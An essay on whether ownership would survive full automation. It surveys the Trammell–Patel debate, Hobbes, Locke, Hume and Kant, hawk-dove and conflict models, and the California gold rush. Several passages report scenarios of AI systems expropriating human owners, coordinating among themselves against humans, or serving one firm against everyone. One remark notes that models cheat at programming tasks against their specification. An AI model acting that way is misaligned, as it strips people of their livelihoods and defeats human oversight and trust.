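# Property rights and the power to enforce them in an automated economy

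## What is the question about property after automation?

Property is a set of claims over things, which courts and police enforce in most countries. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask what would happen to property if machines did nearly all work, including that of judges, police and soldiers. Most people would then live on what they own or what others give them, and few could do anything that the economy or the state needed. Whether ownership would still protect them depends on who could enforce it and whether those people or machines had a reason to.

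In an automated economy, a woman might own 1,000 shares in a manufacturing company and have no job, because no employer has any use for her work. Machines run the factories, manage the company and guard the gates. Each year the company pays a dividend of $20 a share, and she lives on the $20,000. The question is what makes the company pay her.

To receive a dividend, a shareholder needs her name on the share registry, the list of who owns the company's shares, on the date that determines who gets paid. The directors also have to declare the dividend, and company law mostly lets them choose not to. Once they do, the company owes her the money and its payment software has to send it. If the money doesn't arrive, she can sue, and a court can order the company to pay. The order doesn't move the money by itself, so somebody may have to freeze the company's bank account or seize machines from its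 factory. If the company's guards block the gate, somebody has to get past them.

In an ordinary year none of this happens. The directors pay because they expect that otherwise they would lose a lawsuit and police would enforce the court's order. Force is used only at the last step, but people comply at the earlier steps because they expect it. Enforcement capacity is the ability to stop others from taking or using a thing, or to make them give it back, by one's own force or someone else's. Like nearly every shareholder today, the shareholder has almost none of her own and relies on the state's. If the registry, the court and the police are machines too, she receives her dividend only as long as whoever directs those machines allows it.

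### Legal title and effective control

Her entry in the registry gives her legal title, which is a claim that a legal system recognises, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Effective control is her actual ability to use the shares, exclude others from them and draw income from them. The economist Yoram Barzel made nearly the same distinction between legal rights and economic rights. *Barzel on Property Rights* (Foss, 2007) quotes him as defining an economic right as a person's net valuation, "in expected terms", of the ability to consume an asset's services, directly or through exchange. This definition depends on what people believe they can do, whatever the law entitles them to. *Economic Property Rights* defines the term more broadly as the ability, again in expected terms, to exercise a choice over a thing, such as a machine, a stream of income or an idea.

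The words "in expected terms" make control a matter of degree. Suppose the shareholder values a payment one year away at 0.95 of the same payment today. That number is her discount factor, δ. Let s be the chance, each year, that she still has her shares when the next dividend falls due, and suppose that once she loses them she never gets them back. A yearly dividend D, starting next year, is then worth

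D × δs / (1 − δs).

With no risk of loss (s equal to 1), her $20,000 a year is worth $380,000. With a 5 per cent risk of loss each year, it is worth about $185,000. The risk cuts her wealth by about half, though her entry in the registry has not changed and she might not notice the risk for a decade.

Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the 'economics of property rights' devalues property and legal rights*, reserves "property" for rights that the law sanctions and uses "possession" for mere control of a resource. Barzel (2015), in *What are 'property rights', and why do they matter?*, replied that these are two different concepts which people often confuse, that both are useful for analysing behaviour, and that transaction costs prevent either kind of right from being complete. The dispute is partly about terminology. Under either usage, a shareholder can have a legal right without control of the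 resource, or control without the legal right, and she can feed herself only from what she controls.

### What full automation changes

Full automation means that machines can do every job, including management, policing and war, at lower cost than people. Economists usually use a less strict definition. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) requires only that machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. Under that definition people may still work, even for very high wages, and the police could still be human, which is the difference that matters for a question about enforcement.

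An economy's income goes either to workers as wages or to the owners of machines, land and companies, and wages have long taken about 60 per cent, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains in his *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, from June 2026. Wages held up through two centuries of mechanisation because some of the work still required people. Once a machine can do a whole job, no employer who cares only about output will pay a worker more than the machine costs, and that cost can fall below the price of the worker's food. The rest of the income goes to owners. Under full automation, anyone whom nobody else supports has to be a rentier, someone who lives on income from property rather than work.

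There may be exceptions. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, said in that conversation that customers may go on paying for a human presence, such as a doctor who delivers a diagnosis in person. Trammell thought it could go either way, but his central prediction was that such services would take a negligible share of spending. Even if Imas is right, these jobs would give people an income but little power over anyone, since a strike by baristas, for example, would not stop a power station or an army.

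Leverage here means anything a person or group can do or withhold that would hurt others who ignore them. Workers can stop working. Wage earners pay much of the tax that funds governments, so a government that ruins them damages its own finances. Armies and police forces need recruits, and recruits sometimes refuse to fire on their neighbours. Under full automation, strikes would not halt production, there would be hardly any wages to tax, and machines would replace soldiers and police. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit added that states also depend on people to do their administrative thinking, and that this dependence would shrink at roughly the same time as labour's share of income. People would therefore come to live entirely off their property in the same years that they lost the means to make others respect their claims to it.

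Trammell and Patel are less pessimistic. They write that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being necessary for production, and that the ability to destroy may stay widespread even when few people are needed for production. Kulveit replied that their example, engineered viruses, threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. That seems right about viruses, but it doesn't settle whether some other threat would work better against such a state.

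Imas raised a related worry about universal basic income, that people who depend on a government cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power. He contrasted this with universal basic capital, under which everyone owns shares. Patel asked whether any government programme would carry the same danger, and Imas answered that a shareholder has property rights. But the cheque and the dividend both depend on the same courts and police. Shares may well be safer, since a government can cut a benefit in one budget but has to break a more general rule to seize shares. That extra protection lasts only while breaking the rule still has consequences for the government.

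In mid-2026 the economy was still far from fully automated. Imas reported in June that the Budget Lab at Yale could barely detect an effect of AI on American employment, except perhaps slower growth in jobs for junior programmers. Trammell noted that even in computers and electronics, capital received only about half of the value across the whole supply chain. But employment lags behind what AI systems can do, so these figures are a poor guide to how fast the remaining work will be automated.

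### The exchange of December 2025 and January 2026

The question reached a wide audience through an essay on inequality that Trammell and Patel published on 29 December 2025. They argued that without a steep, global tax on capital, full automation would let inequality grow without limit, until nearly everything belonged to those who were richest at the transition and then saved and invested most. In a note introducing the essay, Patel wrote that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would probably end up "controlling all the galaxies".

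Several readers thought the essay had skipped the hard question of whether property rights would survive. Zvi collected their replies in *Dos Capital*, a blog post published in the following days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, objected to the presumption that a superintelligent machine would care about property titles assigned by human legal systems. He compared relying on such titles to claiming ownership of the sea with a note in crayon. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, could not see why anyone expected ownership to survive changes this large, since historically it had not. Kulveit mocked the belief as a second level of "cope", in which people who have given up the first level, the belief that their labour will always be valuable, tell themselves the same about their shares in AI companies.

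Zvi wrote that the essay assumes, without saying so, that humans remain the main holders of capital and keep control of their own decisions, that the universe continues to support them, and that everyone respects private property claims indefinitely and at any scale. He agreed that the conclusion about inequality follows from these premises as basic mathematics, but he disputed the premises. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, also found it odd that an AI with such abilities would still answer to humans and to the property law of 2025. He was less worried about the consequences, and asked whether it matters who owns the robots if every material desire is already met. It does matter to the shareholder, because whoever owns the robots can stop meeting her material desires.

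Read literally, Trammell and Patel's essay takes no position on whether property will last. They say they aim to explore what follows if one accepts Piketty's model of inequality in a world where capital drives growth, and they warn readers not to assume that democracy will survive by default. By Zvi's account, Patel later complained that people were misunderstanding him and stressed that inequality itself was the problem. This is a fair defence of the argument against these replies, but a weaker defence of its presentation. Patel's introductory note uses "probably" where the essay uses "if", and the essay goes on to give practical advice (accumulate capital early, get into private AI firms) that is worth following only if somebody honours the shares later.

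Owners can also lose out without expropriation, which means taking property without the owner's consent and without full payment. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, gives the Industrial Revolution as an example. Until then, capital had meant farmland worked by tenants, but industry changed what counted as capital. Landowners could keep all their land and still lose control of the economy to people who owned other things. Kulveit used this argument to predict that AI systems would spot and acquire the new forms of capital first, so the human share would shrink towards zero without any theft.

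The best defence of the view that ownership might last came in a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, a LessWrong post that attacked that view. The commenter, evidently the blogger Scott Alexander, reasoned that if AI systems turn out safe at all, they will probably follow a written specification much like today's, which tells them to serve users, obey the law and defer to some corporate board. Policy-makers would then consult these systems, and the new order would develop from the existing one. Money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace it. The argument doesn't require anyone to be especially benevolent, but it does require AI systems to follow their specification, and other commenters replied that current models already break theirs when they cheat at programming tasks.

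### Who the controller might be

Alexander and Yudkowsky were picturing somewhat different worlds. A controller is whoever can direct the most capable AI systems and machines, and the shareholder's prospects depend heavily on who that is.

The controller may be a state. Because a state makes the law, it can take an owner's shares by changing the title itself. If parliament nationalises the company and the registry deletes her name, she has no legal claim left. A state can also put pressure on owners without changing their titles. In a post on the dispute between the American government and the AI company Anthropic, Patel wrote that the government had threatened to destroy the firm as a private business because it would not sell on the government's terms. The threatened supply-chain restriction would require Amazon, Google, Nvidia and others to keep Anthropic's model out of their Pentagon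 work. Patel thought Anthropic could survive this for now, but that the same restriction would do far more harm once those companies used AI in everything they did. If a government can do this to a firm, the firm may not be the controller even if it builds the most capable systems.

A small group or a single firm might take control instead, and the registry could then stay the same while the machines stopped following it. Commenters on *On Owning Galaxies* argued over how hard this would be. Alexander thought it would be very hard for a chief executive acting alone, who would have to replace the company's safety researchers with people both loyal and extremely competent, and retrain every important model over months without anyone alerting the government. One reply cited Stalin, who rose by appointing loyal people to key posts. Another raised the possibility that the company as a whole might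 use its systems for its own benefit against everyone else. That version is harder to dismiss because most of the people Alexander counted on to object work for the company or own it and would stand to gain, which would leave the government as the main check.

AI systems may instead act without human direction. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026) describes a world around 2100 in which AI systems with lasting desires of their own have spent decades inside the human property system and do basically all the work, while people live off the land and companies they own. No electorate, board or general directs the AI systems in that world, so any reason to pay shareholders must be one that the AI systems themselves have. Assadi would give AI systems property rights of their own, so that they have a stake in the legal system that also protects shareholders' property. Zvi expects that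 AI systems could coordinate to respect one another's property and expropriate humans, which he says has often happened to groups with much wealth and little power.

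## Do property rights exist only where someone can enforce them?

Suppose the company's machines stop sending the shareholder her dividend, and no court or police force can make them resume. One could say that the company is robbing her, or that she no longer owns anything for it to steal. Philosophers have disagreed about cases like this since the seventeenth century. They had kings, hunters and colonies in mind, but much of what they wrote depends on the parties' relative strength, which automation would change.

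### Hobbes and Bentham: property comes from power

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagined people living without any government. He wrote that where there is no common power there is no law, and where there is no law nothing is unjust. There is also "no mine and thine distinct", and a thing belongs to whoever can get it, for as long as he can keep it. In his view, people have only effective control of things until some power can make everyone else keep off.

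Hobbes thought people want such a power because they are roughly equal. He opened the same chapter by observing that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. Since nobody is safe, everybody has a reason to submit to a sovereign. A party that nobody could kill would have no such reason. In a later chapter, on the kingdom of God, Hobbes wrote that a man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule all the others at his own discretion. He also held that a subject's property keeps out other subjects but not the sovereign. If the controller is the sovereign, then, the shareholder has no property rights against it.

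Jeremy Bentham, in *Principles of the Civil Code*, held that security is entirely the work of the laws. He defined property as the expectation of drawing certain advantages from a thing. A lone hunter can expect to keep the game he has hidden only while nobody finds his cave, he stays awake and he is stronger than his rivals. Law turns this weak expectation into one on which people can plan their lives, and Bentham concluded that property and law are born together and die together. His view is close to Barzel's economic right, which is also an expectation, except that Bentham thought only law could make the expectation strong. But he used "law" broadly enough to include an agreement among a few hunters to leave one another's catch alone.

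Bentham added that the law cannot create a right for one person without putting an obligation on another. The shareholder's right to $20,000 a year consists in the company's obligation to pay it. If nobody can hold the company to that obligation, Bentham would say she has no right. He also thought legislators owed the greatest respect to expectations that their own laws had created, so he did not mean this as a licence to confiscate. But nobody can hold a legislator to that duty unless his subjects have some leverage.

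### Locke and Kant: property without a state

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that property comes before any government. He held that each person owns himself and his labour. Someone who gathers acorns under an oak has mixed his labour with them and so owns them, at least where enough equally good ones are left for others. The gatherer needs nobody's consent, Locke wrote, because he would starve if he had to wait for all mankind to give it.

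Locke argues that people without a state have property rights but lack protection for them. Their enjoyment of property is "very unsafe, very unsecure", because there is no settled law, no impartial judge and often no power to carry out a just sentence. A sentence can therefore be just even when nobody can carry it out. On this view, an owner who faces a far stronger party keeps her right, and the stronger party wrongs her by taking her goods.

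The details of Locke's theory are less comforting. Locke tied title to use and regarded unimproved land as waste. He estimated that an acre in America gave its inhabitants less than a thousandth of the benefit of an equally fertile, cultivated acre in England, and he thought a family could plant in "vacant" inland parts of America without giving anyone reason to complain. A controller whose machines could get a thousand times more out of a field than its human owner could might argue the same way. Locke meant the argument for land still held in common, not land under a settled title, but the stronger party would probably decide which land was in common.

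Locke's labour argument is also hard to apply when AI systems do the labour. He counted the turf his servant cut and the grass his horse ate as his own, which suggests that the owner of a machine owns what it makes. But he also held that every person owns their own labour. If some AI systems are persons, they would own theirs, and a shareholder would need to show that these systems had agreed to work for her company.

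Immanuel Kant's position lies between Locke's and Bentham's. In *Private right*, part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he called a thing mine if another person would wrong me by using it without my consent. He held that it must be possible for a thing to be mine even when I am not holding it. Someone who snatches an apple from my hand interferes with my body, but someone who picks up an apple I left on a table wrongs me only if the apple remained mine after I put it down. Kant called this relation to a thing "merely rightful possession", as opposed to physical possession.

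Merely rightful possession of an apple obliges everyone else to leave it alone. Kant did not think that one person's will could impose such an obligation by itself. Only a public authority that acts for everyone and can settle disputes conclusively can do that. Without one, people can acquire things only provisionally. *The Metaphysics of Morals* therefore seems to treat property as both a natural right and a convention. *What Is Provisional Right?* (2022) proposes to reconcile the two by reading "provisional" as marking what an act of acquisition lacks when no public authority stands behind it, rather than as naming a special kind of right. On a rival reading, others have a duty to leave provisional holdings alone even without a public authority, and the holder may compel them to comply.

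On either reading, force alone is not enough for a conclusive right. If a controller guarded the shareholder's assets only because it chose to, they would be safe, but she would have no conclusive right to them, since the protection would still depend on one private party's will. She would need an authority that also bound the controller. Kant wrote that rights could hold conclusively only in a universal association of states, so even today's titles fall somewhat short of his standard.

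### Hume: property as a convention

David Hume thought that people invented property and could do so without a state or even a promise. In *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740), he pointed out that possessions, unlike peace of mind or bodily health, can pass to somebody else without losing their value, and that there are never enough of them. Each person therefore sees that it is in his interest to leave other people's goods alone, provided they do the same for him. Two men rowing a boat keep time without having promised to, and respect for possession grows in the same way, slowly, as people learn the harm of breaking the rule. Elsewhere in the same book, Hume wrote that self-love was the real origin of the laws of justice.

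All of this depends on the condition introduced by "provided". Eleven years later, in "Of Justice", a chapter of the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume asked what would happen if one side had nothing to offer in return. He imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could not resist or ever make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. The laws of humanity would bind people to give them "gentle usage", but people would be under no restraint of justice towards them, and the creatures could have no property against such masters. Hume wrote that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions", and they would have to give up at once whatever people wanted.

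In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier notes that these creatures can obey, hand over possessions and resent their position. They are fully rational, but they neither take part in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them. A population of shareholders with no power to enforce their rights, facing machines that can outfight and outthink them, would closely fit this description.

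Hume gave three real examples. He thought animals were plainly in this position. Europeans, he wrote, had imagined themselves just as superior to Native Americans and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". So gentle usage, the only protection Hume left to the weak, had failed in one of his own cases. Men in many nations had also denied women all property and were strong enough to continue, but Hume thought women could usually break up the men's alliance through their ties to individual men. A weaker party may then gain rights if the stronger one cannot stay united, which raises the separate issue of conventions among several powerful parties.

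Hume also thought that extreme abundance would make property pointless, as nobody divides up the air. Automation could make everything cheap without removing the problem in this way. In Hume's example, anyone who loses a thing can pick up another just as good. People could not do that with goods made in factories behind someone else's gates, however many the factories made.

### The convention as a game

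The biologist John Maynard Smith developed the hawk-dove game to explain why animals so often settle contests without a serious fight, and the economist Robert Sugden later used it to work out a theory of property much like Hume's. Two players meet over a prize worth 10. Each can play hawk, which means fighting for it, or dove, which means giving way if the other fights. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves get 5 each on average. If two hawks meet, the winner gets 10 and the loser suffers a cost of 40. Between equals, each hawk can therefore expect

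0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15.

If the players cannot tell owner from intruder, the game settles at a point where each plays hawk a quarter of the time. One meeting in sixteen is then a fight, and the average payoff is 3.75. Suppose instead that everyone can see who had the thing first, and that everyone fights as an owner and gives way as an intruder. A player who is the owner half the time gets 10 in those meetings and nothing in the others, or 5 on average. Possession is secure without police because nobody gains by breaking the rule. An intruder who attacks gets −15 instead of 0, and an owner who won't defend his goods gets 5 instead of 10.

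The rule works only if intruders believe that owners will fight, even though an owner who met a determined attacker would do better to yield, for a payoff of 0, than to fight, for a payoff of −15. The opposite rule, under which owners always yield to intruders, would be just as stable in this simple game. Sugden argues that people settled on respect for possession because it is a focal point, meaning that each person expects the others to settle on it too. It helps that who holds a thing is usually easy to see.

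Strength affects the payoff from attacking by changing the probability p that the attacker wins. If the owner resists, the attacker's expected payoff is 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40.

| Attacker's chance of winning | Attacker's expected payoff if the owner resists | Owner's expected payoff from resisting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −15 | −15 |
| 75% | −2.5 | −27.5 |
| 80% | 0 | −30 |
| 90% | 5 | −35 |
| 99% | 9.5 | −39.5 |

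The convention can survive a fair amount of inequality in strength. Someone who wins three fights out of four still loses on average by attacking. With more than an 80 per cent chance of winning, a player gains on average by attacking whether or not the owner resists. At 99 per cent, attacking yields 9.5 if the owner resists and the full 10 if the owner sensibly gives way. Fear of a weak owner then no longer deters a strong player, but a weak player still has reason not to attack a strong owner, because the expected result is −39.5. The weak therefore continue to respect the property of the strong without having their own respected, as Hume described.

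A weak owner could still deter attacks by making the attacker's rare defeats very damaging. If the attacker had a 1 per cent chance of losing, the loss from a defeat would have to reach 990, or 99 times the prize, before attacking stopped being worthwhile. This is roughly the hope behind Trammell and Patel's remark that the ability to destroy may stay widespread. Equal strength doesn't guarantee respect for property either. If the loss from a defeat were only 5, attacking an equally strong owner would bring an expected gain of 2.5, and the convention would fail.

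The game fixes each side's strength in advance, whereas in other models the parties choose how much to arm. It also has only two players, one prize and no later rounds. A stronger party might hold back because it gains more from trade, or because other powerful parties would react. The game includes neither possibility, so the result at 99 per cent removes only one reason for leaving the weak alone, the fear that they will fight back.

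### Hart on equality and law

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, extended the point from possession to law as a whole. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he listed five facts that give people a reason to have rules about violence, property and promises. People are vulnerable to attack, roughly equal in strength, only somewhat altruistic, short of resources, and limited in understanding and willpower. He stressed that any of these facts could have been different, and that the reasons for the rules would then change too.

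Hart gave rough equality more weight than any of the others. No individual can dominate the rest for long without help, since even the strongest has to sleep. This makes mutual restraint worthwhile and punishment possible, because the people who support the law can normally overpower those who break it. If some were vastly stronger, the weak would submit on the best terms they could get and live under the "protection" of the strong. Hart thought relations between states already showed this. States had differed so much in strength that nobody could organise sanctions against the powerful ones, and international law had stayed away from matters they considered vital.

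Hart's examples suggest that law could survive even if a controller became far stronger than everyone else. He pointed out that a society must offer mutual restraint to some of its members but need not offer it to all. Slave-owning societies had laws, and slave owners could be scrupulous about one another's rights. Nazi Germany and South Africa had laws too. He wrote that the size of the group rulers can hold down depends on the rulers' means of coercion, their solidarity and discipline, and the subjects' inability to organise. He warned that a central legal system brings a risk of oppression for those "with whose support it can dispense". In an economy where machines replace workers, soldiers and officials, that group could include nearly everybody. The law might then continue among the controllers, or among the AI systems, but no longer protect shareholders. Zvi expects something close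 to this.

### How defenders of moral rights reply

Those who believe in moral rights answer that these arguments explain when people will respect a right, not when somebody has one. A slave in a stable slave-owning society, for example, may have no way to make his resentment felt. Taken literally, Hume's account implies that a master who seizes what this slave has made is unkind but not unjust. Most people today would treat this as a reason to reject the account. Hume could reply that human beings are never really so unequal, and that the Europeans in America only imagined they were. That reply works for slavery and conquest, but it would not help people who faced machines that really were so much stronger.

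Another argument is that people normally ask the police to recover a bicycle because it already belongs to them. If it belonged to them only because the police would recover it, they would have no ground for complaint when the police refused. A follower of Hobbes can partly answer this by saying that the police are breaking the sovereign's rules. That answer fails when the sovereign takes the bicycle, and Hobbes accepted that the owner then has no ground for complaint.

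Hume did leave the weak with a moral claim to gentle usage, but that claim doesn't let them decide what happens to their possessions. A kind controller could feed and house a shareholder and still transfer her shares to somebody else if it thought this would do more good, whereas she may refuse the transfer if the shares are her property.

Even so, the moral argument supports some claims better than others. Locke wrote that everyone, once born, has a right to preservation, and so to food and drink. He also wrote that under governments the laws regulate property. A thousand shares in a manufacturing company exist only through company law, unlike acorns gathered from under a tree. The shareholder may well have a moral right to enough to live on, and some moral claim to have others keep to the rules under which she invested. It is harder to argue that she has a natural right to $20,000 a year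 from machines she neither built nor runs. Someone can consistently believe in natural property rights and doubt that the wealth of an automated economy should be divided according to today's share registries.

### Moral rights, legal rights and security

People who argue about enforcement often conflate three claims: that moral rights require it, that legal rights require it, and that secure possession requires it. The case for each is quite different.

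The arguments above do not show that a moral right needs enforcement. Hobbes concluded that it does because he thought justice exists only under a common power, and Hume because he thought the rules of justice are binding only because they are useful. Locke and Kant accepted neither premise. The hawk-dove game gives them no reason to, since it only predicts what self-interested players will do. An unenforced moral right can also have practical effects, but only through the motives of whoever could violate it. A controller that cared about such rights might honour them, but the shareholder could not make it care.

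A single legal right can exist where no one can enforce it, but only if officials generally apply the legal system it belongs to. *Hart´s The Concept of Law* attributes to Hobbes, Bentham and John Austin the view that every legal duty comes with a sanction, ultimately physical force. Hart objected that many laws impose no duties and rest on no sanctions, according to EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart*, and he saw good reason to count international law as law even though it had no central means of enforcement. A creditor whose debtor has fled abroad with the money still has a valid judgment, because courts and officials apply the system's rules in general. If machine judges and registrars stopped applying company law altogether, the shareholder's entry would no longer give her a legal right. If they stopped applying it only to her, she would still have legal title but no income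 from it to buy food.

Hobbes, Locke and Hume nearly agree that secure possession depends on force. Locke thought the right to property existed without a state, but he was as blunt as Hobbes about how little a person could enjoy that right without one. Hume argued that the force need not belong to a state, because among equals the prospect that the owner will resist may be enough.

However, people can hold things for a long time without any power to enforce their ownership if the stronger party sees no gain in taking them or doesn't want to. The shareholder's yearly chance of keeping her shares can be close to 1 even if she is defenceless, but she has no way to stop it from falling.

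## How much can an owner keep against a stronger party?

Unlike the players in the hawk-dove game, people choose how much to spend on locks, guards and weapons, and they can't spend the same money on anything else. The economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled this choice between producing goods and seizing them in 1954, but few others worked on it until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took it up decades later. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) surveys the models that followed. Most of them assume that no court or police force has power over the two sides, so each keeps only what it can secure by force.

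### Dividing resources between producing and fighting

Suppose two sides have R units of resources between them. Side 1 spends x units on force and side 2 spends y. The rest goes into production, where each unit of resources yields one unit of goods, so total output is R − x − y. The two sides then contest all of it, and side 1 wins the share

θx / (θx + y).

Here θ is side 1's advantage per unit. If θ is 100, side 2 has to spend 100 units to match one unit of side 1's spending. The share can also stand for side 1's chance of winning everything, which comes to the same thing for parties who don't mind risk. The two sides' incomes are

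side 1: θx / (θx + y) × (R − x − y)

side 2: y / (θx + y) × (R − x − y).

More force brings a bigger share of a smaller output. Each side therefore adds force until the percentage gain in its share just equals the percentage loss in output. For side 1 this happens when

y / [x(θx + y)] = 1 / (R − x − y),

and for side 2 when

θx / [y(θx + y)] = 1 / (R − x − y).

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. That gives y² = θx², or y = √θ × x, which means that the weaker side spends √θ times as much on force as the stronger one. Putting this into side 2's share gives

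√θx / (θx + √θx) = 1 / (1 + √θ).

Substituting back also gives x + y = R/2, so half of all resources go into force whatever θ is. If each side starts with 100 units, output is always 100, and the results are as follows.

| Advantage per unit (θ) | Stronger side's spending on force | Weaker side's spending on force | Output the weaker side keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 |
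| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

The weaker side arms more heavily as its disadvantage grows, so its share falls only with the square root of θ. But at θ = 100 it puts 91 units into arms to keep 9, when it could have produced 100 if both sides had left each other alone.

It also needs a great deal to spend. At θ = 100, the weaker side must start with more than 45 per cent of all resources for this result to hold, and few owners would have that much against a controller. Suppose instead that the owner has 1 unit and the controller 99. She does best to spend her whole unit on force and produce nothing. If r stands for her resources and S for the controller's, the condition for side 1 then gives her the share

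1 / √(1 + θS/r).

With equal weapons (θ = 1), she gets 10 per cent of output, or 9 units, which is far more than she started with. At θ = 100 she gets about 1 unit, and at θ = 1,000,000 about 0.01.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas also let the two sides differ in how much they can produce. The less productive side then tends to win more, since it gives up less output by fighting. They use this to explain why kings, lords and knights lived better than the people who grew the food. In an automated economy, the same effect could help people, but only while they still have resources left to move from production into force. In that case, if machines outproduced people by the same factor as they outfought them, the two advantages would cancel and people would keep half of everything. Once the owner is putting everything she has into force, her share depends on θS/r alone, and the machines' productivity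 affects only the size of the output. A larger output could still matter a lot to her, since 0.1 per cent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold would equal the whole of the original one.

These percentages aren't measurements. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how spending on force turns into victories, and the square root comes from a formula that economists chose partly for convenience.

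### The paradox of power

If the two sides have equal weapons but unequal wealth, say 140 units and 60, each spends 50 on force. Together they produce 100, and each ends up with 50. The poorer side has spent five-sixths of its resources on force, compared with little more than a third for the richer side. Hirshleifer (1991) named this pattern in *The Paradox of Power*, arguing that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to fight harder. He thought it helped explain why politics redistributes income from rich to poor.

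The paradox fails when a small advantage in force is enough to win nearly everything. Economists model this by raising each side's force to a power m before comparing them. A side with twice its opponent's force wins 67 per cent of the time if m is 1, 80 per cent if m is 2 and 94 per cent if m is 4. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one once m is high enough. The paradox also fails when the poorer side runs out of resources. If m is 1, the two sides end up equal only if the poorer one has more than a third of what the richer one has.

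The paradox of power may also fail between groups. In *The paradox of power revisited*, members of a group compete over shares among themselves but fight together against outsiders. Unproductive members do well inside the group because they give up little by arming, while productive groups usually defeat unproductive ones because they can mobilise more resources. Taxing the rich in a democracy looks like conflict within a group. A population facing a controller with its own factories and army looks more like conflict between groups, where the poor have little reason to expect the paradox to hold.

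### Why the two sides usually settle, and on what terms

Fighting destroys things, so both sides can usually do better by agreeing on a division. Suppose property worth 100 is at stake, a fight would destroy 20 of it, and the weaker side has a 10 per cent chance of winning the rest. If they fight, the weaker side can expect 0.1 × 80 = 8 and the stronger side 0.9 × 80 = 72. The weaker side will refuse anything below 8, and the stronger side will refuse to give up more than 100 − 72 = 28, so any settlement will give the weaker side between 8 and 28.

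Where they settle within that range depends on how they bargain. If the stronger side can make one final offer, the weaker side gets 8. If they evenly split the 20 they save by not fighting, the weaker side gets 10 on top of its 8, or 18. Either way, the settlement needs no court, because each side's ability to fight enforces it.

Now suppose a fight would destroy only 1, and the weaker side's chance of winning is 0.1 per cent. The weaker side could expect 0.001 × 99, or about 0.1, from fighting, and the stronger side about 98.9. A settlement would therefore leave the weaker side with between about 0.1 and 1.1. If the shareholder were bargaining over her $20,000 a year on these terms, she would accept an offer of $220, and perhaps one of $20. She might even sign a document giving up the rest. Force that is precise and destroys little therefore removes an owner's protection even if it is never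 used.

Two equally strong sides gain more by settling than by fighting. Suppose each starts with 100 units and war destroys a fifth of output. If they expect war, each spends 50 on force and ends up with 40. If they expect to settle and split the savings from peace, each spends 44 on force and ends up with 56. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that norms against threats can make both sides richer even without a government, because threats then count for less in bargaining and each side gains less by arming.

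Wars still happen, partly because each side knows its own strength better than its opponent does and has reason to exaggerate it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress another cause, which applies even when both sides know everything. War can eliminate a rival for good, so the winner no longer has to arm. In their two-period model with m equal to 1, two equally strong sides that care about the next period as much as this one (a discount factor of 1) prefer war if it destroys less than a fifth of what they are contesting. War becomes more attractive the more patient they are. A controller has no such reason to attack an unarmed shareholder, because it spends nothing on guarding against her. It would have one if owners began to build a deterrent, so a partly built deterrent may be more dangerous than none.

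People can also fail to settle when a settlement is available. Clay (2005), in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, studied California's squatter wars of the 1850s and 1860s, when land ownership was extremely uncertain. Enforceable contracts could have limited the damage, but the parties rarely used them.

### Mining claims in the California gold rush

California had provided a cleaner test a few years earlier. Gold was found there on 24 January 1848. In February the American military governor abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights without replacing them. Until 1866 the miners were legally trespassers on federal land. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, used this gap in the law to study how property begins. The army could not keep order in the mines. It paid its soldiers $7 a month, and their number in California fell from about 1,059 in April 1847 to about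 660 during 1848, partly through discharges and desertions.

Umbeck reasoned that if nobody could keep others off good land, miners would crowd onto it until they earned no more there than the going wage elsewhere. An agreement to exclude latecomers would prevent this, but negotiating and enforcing it would take time and effort. He predicted that miners would write contracts once the land was valuable enough. This follows only if the costs of an agreement rise more slowly than the value of the land, which he assumed.

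*Might Makes Rights* (Umbeck, 1981) argues that the ability to use force determines who gets what. A miner has no reason to accept less by agreement than he could hold by force. If miners are armed and roughly equal in strength, their claims should therefore be roughly equal in value, with smaller plots where the ground is richer.

Umbeck relied on the codes that miners drew up in each mining district, and concluded that these codes established secure claims even without an effective legal authority. *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* reaches a similar conclusion from eyewitness accounts. Individual miners held small claims and had to keep working them. They respected one another's claims because they expected the holders to defend their rights under the local code, and they accepted arbitrators' decisions. This behavior is close to the convention Sugden described.

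Other historians doubt that the claims were secure. *Order Without Law?* describes the gold rush as a race for a few very rich deposits, and says the codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim-jumpers as to those of claim holders. The result was chronic insecurity and litigation. Clay and Wright add in *Gold Rush Legacy* that jumping a claim became the most common way to acquire one, because the rules often favored a newcomer who would put the ground to use sooner. Research by the historian Randolph Roth, reported in Mises Wire, also found high murder rates in frontier California and Oregon.

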